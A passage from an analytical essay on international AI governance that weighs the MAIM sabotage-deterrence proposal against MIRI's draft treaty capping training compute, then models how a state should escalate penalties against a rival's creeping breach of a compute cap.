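In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that governments may watch the wrong things, because chips and data centres are easier to count than new ideas. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. A government could miss such a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud service. Either mistake could be disastrous. Spying is also risky, because agents who monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods.

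Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems builds the next generation without human help, is a usable threshold because it would clearly justify a response. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. Governments could clarify the limits on AI through continuing talks, and if talks failed, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

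The example of cyberattacks is weakened by a difference between blackouts and automated research. A vague threat can cover a blackout across half a country because it is a single, obvious event, but automating research involves a long series of small changes, each with a commercial purpose, and a vague limit makes it easier to claim that the latest one is harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer on whether states can see inside a rival's project. They argue that security at most AI companies is so lax that capable intelligence services can already find out a great deal. But Arnold thinks Chinese companies are probably much harder to penetrate than Western ones, so the United States might see less than China. Intelligence services would also find out less as soon as companies improved their security.

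### Whether the ladder could keep up

Gradual escalation takes time. Rolling Thunder lasted more than three and a half years, and even the bombing of Serbia took 78 days. Hendrycks and Khoja report Abecassis's objection that a recursion might take only days to weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

"Months to years" covers very different situations. In an invented example, rivals need 30 days to notice that a recursion has begun. They start with covert sabotage, then allow 30 days at each stage to see the effect and agree on the next step. Open cyberattacks begin on day 60 and physical attacks on day 90. If the recursion takes six months, the physical attacks begin about three months before it finishes. If it takes ten weeks, the open cyberattacks begin ten days before it finishes. If it takes two weeks, it finishes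 before the rivals notice it. The example leaves out any delay that sabotage might cause, which would help the rivals, but it also assumes they make every decision on time.

Governments that feared being too late might skip the lower rungs. Arnold describes how this could spiral, with each side expecting an attack if it seems close to success and so considering attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right, since rival states would spy on each other and plan sabotage anyway. But their reply gives little reason to think a published ladder would slow a government that believed it had only a few weeks to act.

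As a fallback, they say the inspections set up under MAIM could support an earlier threshold if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to be a safe one. This concedes much of the case made by Abecassis, who also wants earlier thresholds, based on things outsiders can monitor, such as chip production and large concentrations of computing power.

### What a state gains by complying

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised an objection based on Schelling's condition that the target must be able to avoid the harm by giving in. A state would lose its AI programme whether it halted development itself or rivals sabotaged it, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote the analysts as saying that it would bear "essentially the same costs" in both cases.

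Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to a state, and sabotage would stop it nine times in ten. Continuing is then worth 10 on average, so if halting is worth nothing, the state should continue even though it will probably fail.

Suppose the state also has an ordinary AI industry worth 40, which it keeps if it halts. If its rivals' attacks would destroy that industry along with the project, continuing is worth a tenth of 140, or 14, so halting is better. But if the rivals spare the ordinary industry, the state keeps its 40 either way, and continuing is worth 50. Precise sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it also removes the state's reason to comply. To change the state's mind, the rivals have to threaten more than the project, which means climbing towards the most dangerous part of the ladder.

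Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the steps would be useful even against a state that refused to comply. The steps would make it spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might steer it towards less risky methods. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences if it expected such a response. The first part of this reply is persuasive, but it defends MAIM as a way of slowing a rival down, while the objection concerned deterrence.

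### Signalling and adaptation under MAIM

A published ladder partly answers the signalling argument. If the target knows what comes after covert sabotage, it is less likely to mistake a mild start for the most its rival will do. Abecassis, although critical of MAIM, suggests that climbing step by step might even help a state prove its determination. For now, however, the ladder is only a proposal in a paper. Threats to use the upper rungs would also be hard to believe, because the most likely targets have nuclear weapons, and a government in Beijing or Washington could reasonably doubt that its rival would bomb a data centre on its territory.

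The adaptation argument is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that a state could not quickly hide its data centres underground. Building underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. North Vietnam, by contrast, needed only about a year to disperse its oil in drums and small tanks.

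But a company could adapt more cheaply by tightening its security, spreading its work across more sites or looking for methods that need fewer chips. MIRI points out that developers whose training run has been damaged can go back to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed their progress. Abecassis admits that this is a limited sample.

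Hendrycks and Khoja would accept a delay, since they hope MAIM will hold off dangerous projects for some years until states can build something more stable. That is a reasonable aim, but the target would also learn from each attack how to resist the next one.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's alternative begins with a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft, with commentary on most of its articles. MIRI published a much shorter version, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

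The draft avoids the problem of spotting an intelligence recursion by limiting something easier to measure, the amount of arithmetic used to train a system. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. States would also have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed maximum. The agreement would therefore stop frontier development almost completely, a far larger demand than MAIM's. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing useful technology and giving up the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

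In return, a state that complied would know that its rivals had stopped too. If the inspections work, this answers the RAND objection better than anything in MAIM does.

The enforcement articles set out these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | One state notifies another, and informs the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
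| Inspect | The Council approves an inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours |
| Rule | The Council decides whether there was a breach | None stated |
| Restrict | The Council requires more monitoring, further limits on AI work or the surrender of hardware | None stated |
| Sanction | The Council calls for sanctions | None stated |
| Protective action | States use cyber operations, seizure or military force to stop the activity, as a last resort | Must stop once the threat has ended |

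The drafters describe the timetable as one of "hours and days". They hope that rulings will come fast enough for states to wait for them before using force.

A state that took protective action would have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. These rules come much closer to Schelling's conditions than the 2026 American demands on Iran, which changed from week to week. The draft also asks other members not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or retaliate against it, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would probably ignore that request.

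Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium afterward, and the same could easily happen with chips. Under the draft, protective action ends once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone, and an attack might make verification very difficult.

### Whether the draft answers the two arguments

The draft handles signalling fairly well. A request for an explanation looks less like hesitation when it is the required first step and has a five-day deadline. NATO gained a similar advantage in 1995 by agreeing in advance on what would trigger bombing of the Bosnian Serbs. To address creeping breaches, the draft requires members to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state could not excuse a breach by saying it was small.

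But the Council chooses each response from its list, and no breach triggers one automatically. A cautious Council could answer each small breach with slightly more monitoring, much as the Europeans answered Iran with protests.

The Council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act. If one accused the other of a breach, the accused could block the inspection, the ruling and the penalties. The draft would still let the accuser take protective action on credible evidence. But in a dispute between them, the kind that matters most, the ladder could lose its middle rungs and leave only complaints, unilateral sanctions and force. The Iran agreement avoided this problem with snapback, which nobody could veto.

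The draft also gives the target less time to adapt. Officials could watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before the inspection and search people and vehicles leaving it. Large clusters would already be monitored, so a state would find it harder to prepare in secret. But it would still have the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that openly broke the agreement might reach superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. MIRI adds that a state can leave on 12 months' notice, though it must help the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

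Better methods could also weaken the limits without anyone breaking them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22, and nobody would have to report the training. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. In an emergency, it also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds at once for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. Research is much harder to monitor than data centres, and the drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed.

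## Gradual or heavy responses to a creeping breach of AI limits

The existing proposals list possible responses to a breach of AI limits, but they do not work out how large the first response should be or how quickly later ones should grow. In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, have agreed to cap the computation either may use to train an AI system. State A exceeds the cap by 10 per cent in the first quarter and increases its use by 10 per cent each quarter after that. By the eighth quarter it is using 2.1 times the cap. State B can see roughly what is happening and has to decide what to do. The figures in this case are illustrative, except where a named source supplies them.

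### Why no single step seems worth a fight

State A is using salami tactics, and its breach grows, in Schelling's phrase, "by imperceptible degrees". State B put up with 1.1 times the cap in the spring, so it would find it awkward to call 1.21 times the cap an outrage in the summer.

Each step also gains State A very little. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slow end of that range, using 10 per cent more computation puts State A about one month ahead of where it would otherwise be, and using 2.1 times the cap puts it about eight months ahead. At the fast end, even 2.1 times the cap puts it only about two months ahead. Officials in State B who want to avoid a confrontation could truthfully say that this quarter's breach hardly matters. But if the agreement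 also slowed research, extra computation would give State A a longer lead.

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) describes crises as contests in which one state looks for ways to gain ground without openly attacking, while the other tries to draw lines that prevent it. He found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. He usually calls such a move a fait accompli. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) gives the example of a robber who grabs a man's wallet and bets that the man won't fight to get it back.

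According to Altman, a red line is easier to get around if it is arbitrary, imprecise, hard to verify or incomplete. A cap on computation is precise but arbitrary, because nothing special happens at the cap. It is also hard to verify, and it is incomplete because State A can improve its methods, or run a finished system for longer, without exceeding the cap.

Altman's evidence also gives State B some reason for hope. Few states since 1918 have repeatedly taken small pieces of territory from the same neighbour. Small seizures are also risky for State A, which can't be sure that State B will stay patient. Miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which describes his later book on 175 attempts at conquest.

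Altman doubts that clear declarations are enough to prevent a fait accompli. He often prefers a tripwire, such as a small garrison that an intruder would have to attack. For a cap on computing, the nearest equivalent would be a penalty that starts automatically when inspectors report that the cap has been exceeded.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. His 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", asked what happens after inspectors detect a violation, and added that a state might expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

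Iklé thought the injured government would often hesitate, because its long-term policies would seem more important than countering a breach that had already happened. State B might have a trade deal to protect, or might fear that a quarrel about 10 per cent would end the whole agreement. The Europeans had similar reasons for holding back against Iran. Iklé didn't expect world opinion to make up for such hesitation, because public memory is short.

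Iklé distinguished between restorative measures, which return the injured state to the military position it would have had without the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains why Iklé thought restorative measures were weak deterrents. A violator gains if it isn't caught, and if it is, it ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter a violator, the other side had to be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race.

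### How quickly penalties must grow

Suppose State A gains 10 from each breach but loses 12 from the penalty State B imposes each time, perhaps a refusal to sell A some chip-making equipment. A would stay under the cap if it were certain of the penalty, but if it doubts that B will act, it may breach the cap once to find out.

State A can then adapt by finding other suppliers or making the equipment itself. Suppose the penalty loses 25% of its effect each quarter. Under the same measure, A loses 12 the first time, 9 the second and 6.75 the third. From the second breach onward, A gains more than it loses, so a constant penalty no longer deters it.

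To keep its effect at 12, State B has to raise the penalty to 16, then to about 21, and so on, making each step at least a third larger than the last. In general, if a is the share of the effect lost between steps and g is the growth in the penalty, the effect holds steady or rises when

(1 + g) × (1 − a) ≥ 1, which is the same as g ≥ a ÷ (1 − a)

The required growth rises quickly as the target gets better at adapting:

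| Share of effect lost each quarter | Minimum growth per step | Eighth penalty compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 2.1 times as large |
| 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 7.5 times as large |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 128 times as large |

State B will eventually run out of penalties it is willing to impose. If the harshest would have harmed A by 60 at the start, it can still outweigh A's gain of 10 in the seventh quarter, but by the eighth B would need a penalty of 75. Because A adapts, the policy can work only for a limited time, and B's threats should become less believable as that time runs out.

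Shorter gaps between steps help a great deal. If B raises the penalty by a third every month instead of every quarter, A has less time to adapt and each penalty loses only about 9 per cent of its effect. The actual effect on A then rises from 12 in the first month to about 46 in the eighth, even though B follows the same list of penalties.

Some penalties grow over time instead of fading. Schelling observed that landlords rarely evict tenants by force, because shutting off the water and electricity works just as well, though more slowly. An embargo on chips might work the same way if State A can't make its own. It would do little harm in the first quarter and a lot once A's existing chips wore out or became outdated. State B could then keep its penalty constant while the pressure grew. B would do better to look for a penalty that is hard to adapt to than for the one that hurts most on the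 first day.

### The risk of punishing an innocent mistake

The calculation so far applies to a deliberate breach by State A, but the excess might be an accounting error or the work of a company that ignored its government. A heavy response to an innocent mistake could start a spiral in which A concludes that B wanted an excuse to attack its AI industry, and so leaves the agreement.

Let q be the chance that the breach is innocent, S the loss from a heavy response to an innocent state, and D the loss from delaying against a real violator. A heavy response has an expected loss of qS, and delay has an expected loss of (1 − q)D. The heavy response is better if

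qS < (1 − q)D, which is the same as q < D ÷ (S + D)

If S is 100 and D is 20, the heavy response is better only if q is below 20 ÷ 120, or one in six. If State B thinks there is an even chance that the breach is innocent, a heavy response has an expected loss of 50 and waiting has an expected loss of 10.

The deterrence and spiral models differ partly over q, which is near zero in the deterrence model and much higher in the spiral model. State B's best response also depends on D. If D were 100 instead of 20, State B should respond heavily whenever q was below a half, and if D were 300, whenever q was below three-quarters.

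D is probably small for a single 10 per cent step, which supports patience at first. It could be large if the extra computation produced a dangerous system, because gains in capability may be impossible to undo. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, one of four cases of cheating in NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and protested for years, and Moscow agreed in 1989 to take it down. State B could not count on reversing a breach in this way, since, as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model. He also warns that there may be no visible sign before the point of no return, so B would have to guess at D as well as q.

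State B can also try to make S smaller, for example by agreeing on the penalties with State A in advance. Reducing S from 100 to 40 would raise the cut-off from one in six to one in three.

### What inspectors could find out

Inspectors can help State B decide by changing its estimate of q, though they might struggle to in the first quarter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe one method in which inspectors measure the electricity that AI chips use, estimate from this how much computation the chips performed, and compare the estimate with what the operator declared. To avoid being cheated, inspectors would assume that the chips ran efficiently. An honest operator whose chips ran less efficiently would then seem to have done more computation than it declared.

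Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed. If inspectors assume 50 per cent and an honest State A manages only 45, A would seem to have done 11 per cent more computation than it declared, about the same as the first breach in the hypothetical case. By the eighth quarter, the same excuse would require A's chips to have run at only 23 per cent. Salami tactics therefore have a drawback for the violator, because the innocent explanation becomes harder to believe as the slices add up. State B benefits from this only if it keeps measuring from the original cap instead of from last quarter's level.

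Several weak pieces of evidence can together be as convincing as one strong piece. Suppose State B starts with q at 50 per cent, and an inspection method raises an alarm for 70 per cent of real violators and 30 per cent of innocent states. One alarm lowers q to 30 per cent, which doesn't justify a heavy response at the original values of S and D. A second alarm, from an independent method with the same error rates, lowers q to about 15.5 per cent, just below the cut-off of one in six (16.7 per cent) for a heavy response.

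Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use six largely independent verification methods: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. The methods that rely on people could start with fairly little preparation. The technical ones will probably remain open to cheating until engineers make much more progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly expect that inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most verification methods need years of research.

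Small breaches are also easier to hide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives an example in which inspectors test one in every thousand devices that monitor AI chips. If someone has tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. By the same calculation, the chance falls to about 10 per cent if someone has tampered with only 100.

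The choice of limit also affects the quality of the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on the chips a state owns would be simpler to verify than a cap on how it uses them, since inspectors would only have to check for undeclared clusters. Under such a cap, State A would have more trouble blaming its excess on inefficient chips.

State B may also have to convince its allies, which is hard to do with secret intelligence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade many friendly governments of its "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that some governments may find it convenient to dispute American evidence, because accepting it would mean joining in the penalties. Inspectors whom both sides had accepted in advance would be harder to dismiss.

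When the evidence is ambiguous, State B can ask for an explanation, investigate particular sites, or ask for more intrusive inspections than the agreement normally allows. Baker and colleagues also suggest that in extreme cases inspectors could demand that a state switch off suspect clusters while they investigate. This would be expensive for an innocent state and would cover only the clusters that inspectors know about, but it would greatly reduce the loss from delay. If it cut D from 20 to 2, a heavy response would be worthwhile only if q was below about 2 per cent, because B would lose little by waiting for better evidence.

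### Ostrom's evidence for small first penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share resources that anyone could overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined long-lasting arrangements, some of them centuries old, for Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests, and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. She found that most of them used what she called graduated sanctions, in which the first penalty for breaking a rule was surprisingly small and penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record.

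In one Japanese village, many households entered the closed common land early to cut poles for their vegetables. They thought the headman had set the opening date too late, and they might have lost their crops by waiting. The village had them donate money to the local school. A harsh penalty could have turned otherwise reliable neighbours against the rules.

Ostrom thought a small penalty could be enough because it showed the offender that others were watching, and showed everyone else that they were not fools to obey. This requires good monitoring. A farmer waiting for his turn at a Spanish canal had a strong reason to watch the farmer before him, and could do so with almost no effort.

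Two rival states differ from these villages in ways that weaken the comparison. The villagers had to go on living together, many of them could combine against one offender, and a persistent offender could lose access to the water or the land. Their communities could usually survive one more breach, since grass and trees grow back. State A and State B would each be accuser, judge and enforcer in its own case, and a penalty that seems small to one could look to the other like the start of an attack. Other countries might not help much. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them.

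State B can still learn something about State A from a small first penalty. Suppose A is equally likely to be innocent or cheating, and B imposes a minor penalty with a month to get back under the cap. Nine in ten innocent states comply, but only two in ten cheating states do. Out of 100 such cases, 5 innocent states and 40 cheating states would still be over the cap at the deadline. If A is one of them, the chance that it is innocent has fallen from 50 per cent to 11 per cent, which is low enough to justify a heavy response. Hendrycks and Khoja made a similar argument for escalating against a rival that ignores early warnings.

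The result depends on whether innocent states can comply in time. If the month were too short for an honest government to find the error, or if complying meant public humiliation, many innocent states would look guilty. Ostrom's evidence therefore somewhat supports a small first penalty between rivals, but gives much less support to a long series of small ones.

### Matching each step

State B could answer each breach by training a system of the same size. This is Iklé's restorative measure, and it has some advantages. B doesn't need anyone's help, the threat is easy to believe, and the response can't be much more provocative than the breach.

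Matching works best when State B mainly fears falling behind and both states could safely go well beyond the cap. It works poorly if the cap is meant to prevent dangerous systems, because after eight quarters both states would be at 2.1 times the limit. An innocent error could also start a cycle of matching. If A exceeds the cap by mistake and B matches it on purpose, A will see a deliberate breach by B and may match that in turn.

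It also deters poorly. Detection takes time, and if State B notices each step three months late, State A gains a three-month lead each time and faces no penalty for it afterwards.

### One heavy early response

State B could instead respond to the first clear breach by cutting off all chip supplies, imposing broad financial sanctions and threatening to leave the agreement. This leaves A the least time to adapt. This response works best when B is nearly certain that the breach is deliberate, when delay could be disastrous, and when A could quickly make milder penalties useless.

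Those conditions are unlikely to hold for a first breach of 10 per cent. The evidence is weakest at that point, and the breach is too small to persuade many allies. State B also has little left to threaten if State A carries on, as the United States found in Iran.

### An announced ladder with short deadlines

The third rule is a ladder of penalties that State B publishes before any breach. The first is small, the deadlines are short, and the penalties grow much faster than A can adapt. Suppose A loses 12 from the first penalty, and the penalty doubles every month until A returns below the cap. If A adapts at the same rate as before, its actual loss is about 22 after one month, 40 after two and 72 after three. By the time A is ready for its second 10 per cent step, which is worth 10, it faces a far larger penalty.

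The table compares State B's expected loss under the three main choices, in the same terms as before, with S at 100 and D at 20. Waiting a quarter replaces matching, since the loss from matching depends mostly on how dangerous it is for both states to exceed the cap. For the ladder, suppose that one innocent state in ten misses the one-month deadline and suffers the heavy response, and that a month's delay against a real violator causes a loss of a third of D. The table ignores the small loss from the first penalty.

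| Chance that the breach is innocent | Heavy response at once | Wait a quarter | Ladder with a one-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 | 19 | 6.8 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 90 per cent | 90 | 2 | 9.7 |

On these numbers, the ladder is best when q is between about 7 and 57 per cent. Below that range, State B should respond heavily at once, and above it B should keep investigating. The exact bounds mean little, but the ladder does best when B is seriously unsure, which is probably usual early in a creeping breach.

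The ladder of penalties should not restart from the bottom whenever State A briefly returns below the cap, because A could then breach the cap every other quarter and never face more than the first penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to stop a state from building a significant violation out of several ambiguous ones. For example, a 30 per cent chance of a penalty worth 40 amounts to an average penalty of 12.

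The larger danger is that State B will not follow its own timetable. Rapidly growing penalties also harm B more each month, through lost trade and the risk of retaliation, and its officials will find reasons to postpone the next one. After B misses one deadline, A has good reason to expect it to miss others. Making the increases automatic solves this problem but makes it harder to stop after an honest mistake, so human judgement is probably best used before the first penalty and again before any use of force.

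### What the calculations leave out

These calculations value every breach at 10 to State A, but later breaches could be worth much more. In a model by Aarne and Petrie, a state compares staying in an agreement with breaking out and racing its rival. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, breaking out is worthwhile only if the state has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Suppose State A starts with a 50 per cent chance and each unanswered step adds three percentage points. After eight steps its chance is 74 per cent, and one more small step would make it worthwhile to abandon the agreement. The model treats breaking an agreement as all or nothing, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real conduct falls along a range.

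A breach could also be worth less than 10 because of its slower consequences. Blandford argues that states that break security commitments have historically driven others to form hostile alliances, build up their own arms and withhold informal cooperation. State A may care about these consequences even if no single penalty would deter it.

The formulas also leave out what State A wants. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticizes debates about Soviet and Iranian weapons for concentrating on what governments could measure and neglecting the other side's goals. If State A exceeds the cap because it fears falling behind, it might stop if offered better inspections of State B's laboratories, but a state that wants to dominate its rivals would accept the inspections and keep going.

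State A also needs a way to end the penalties after a deliberate breach. Returning below the cap may not be enough, because State B will wonder what else it has missed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state in this position could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. If the ladder included this from the start, a government in State A that wanted to stop would know what it had to do.
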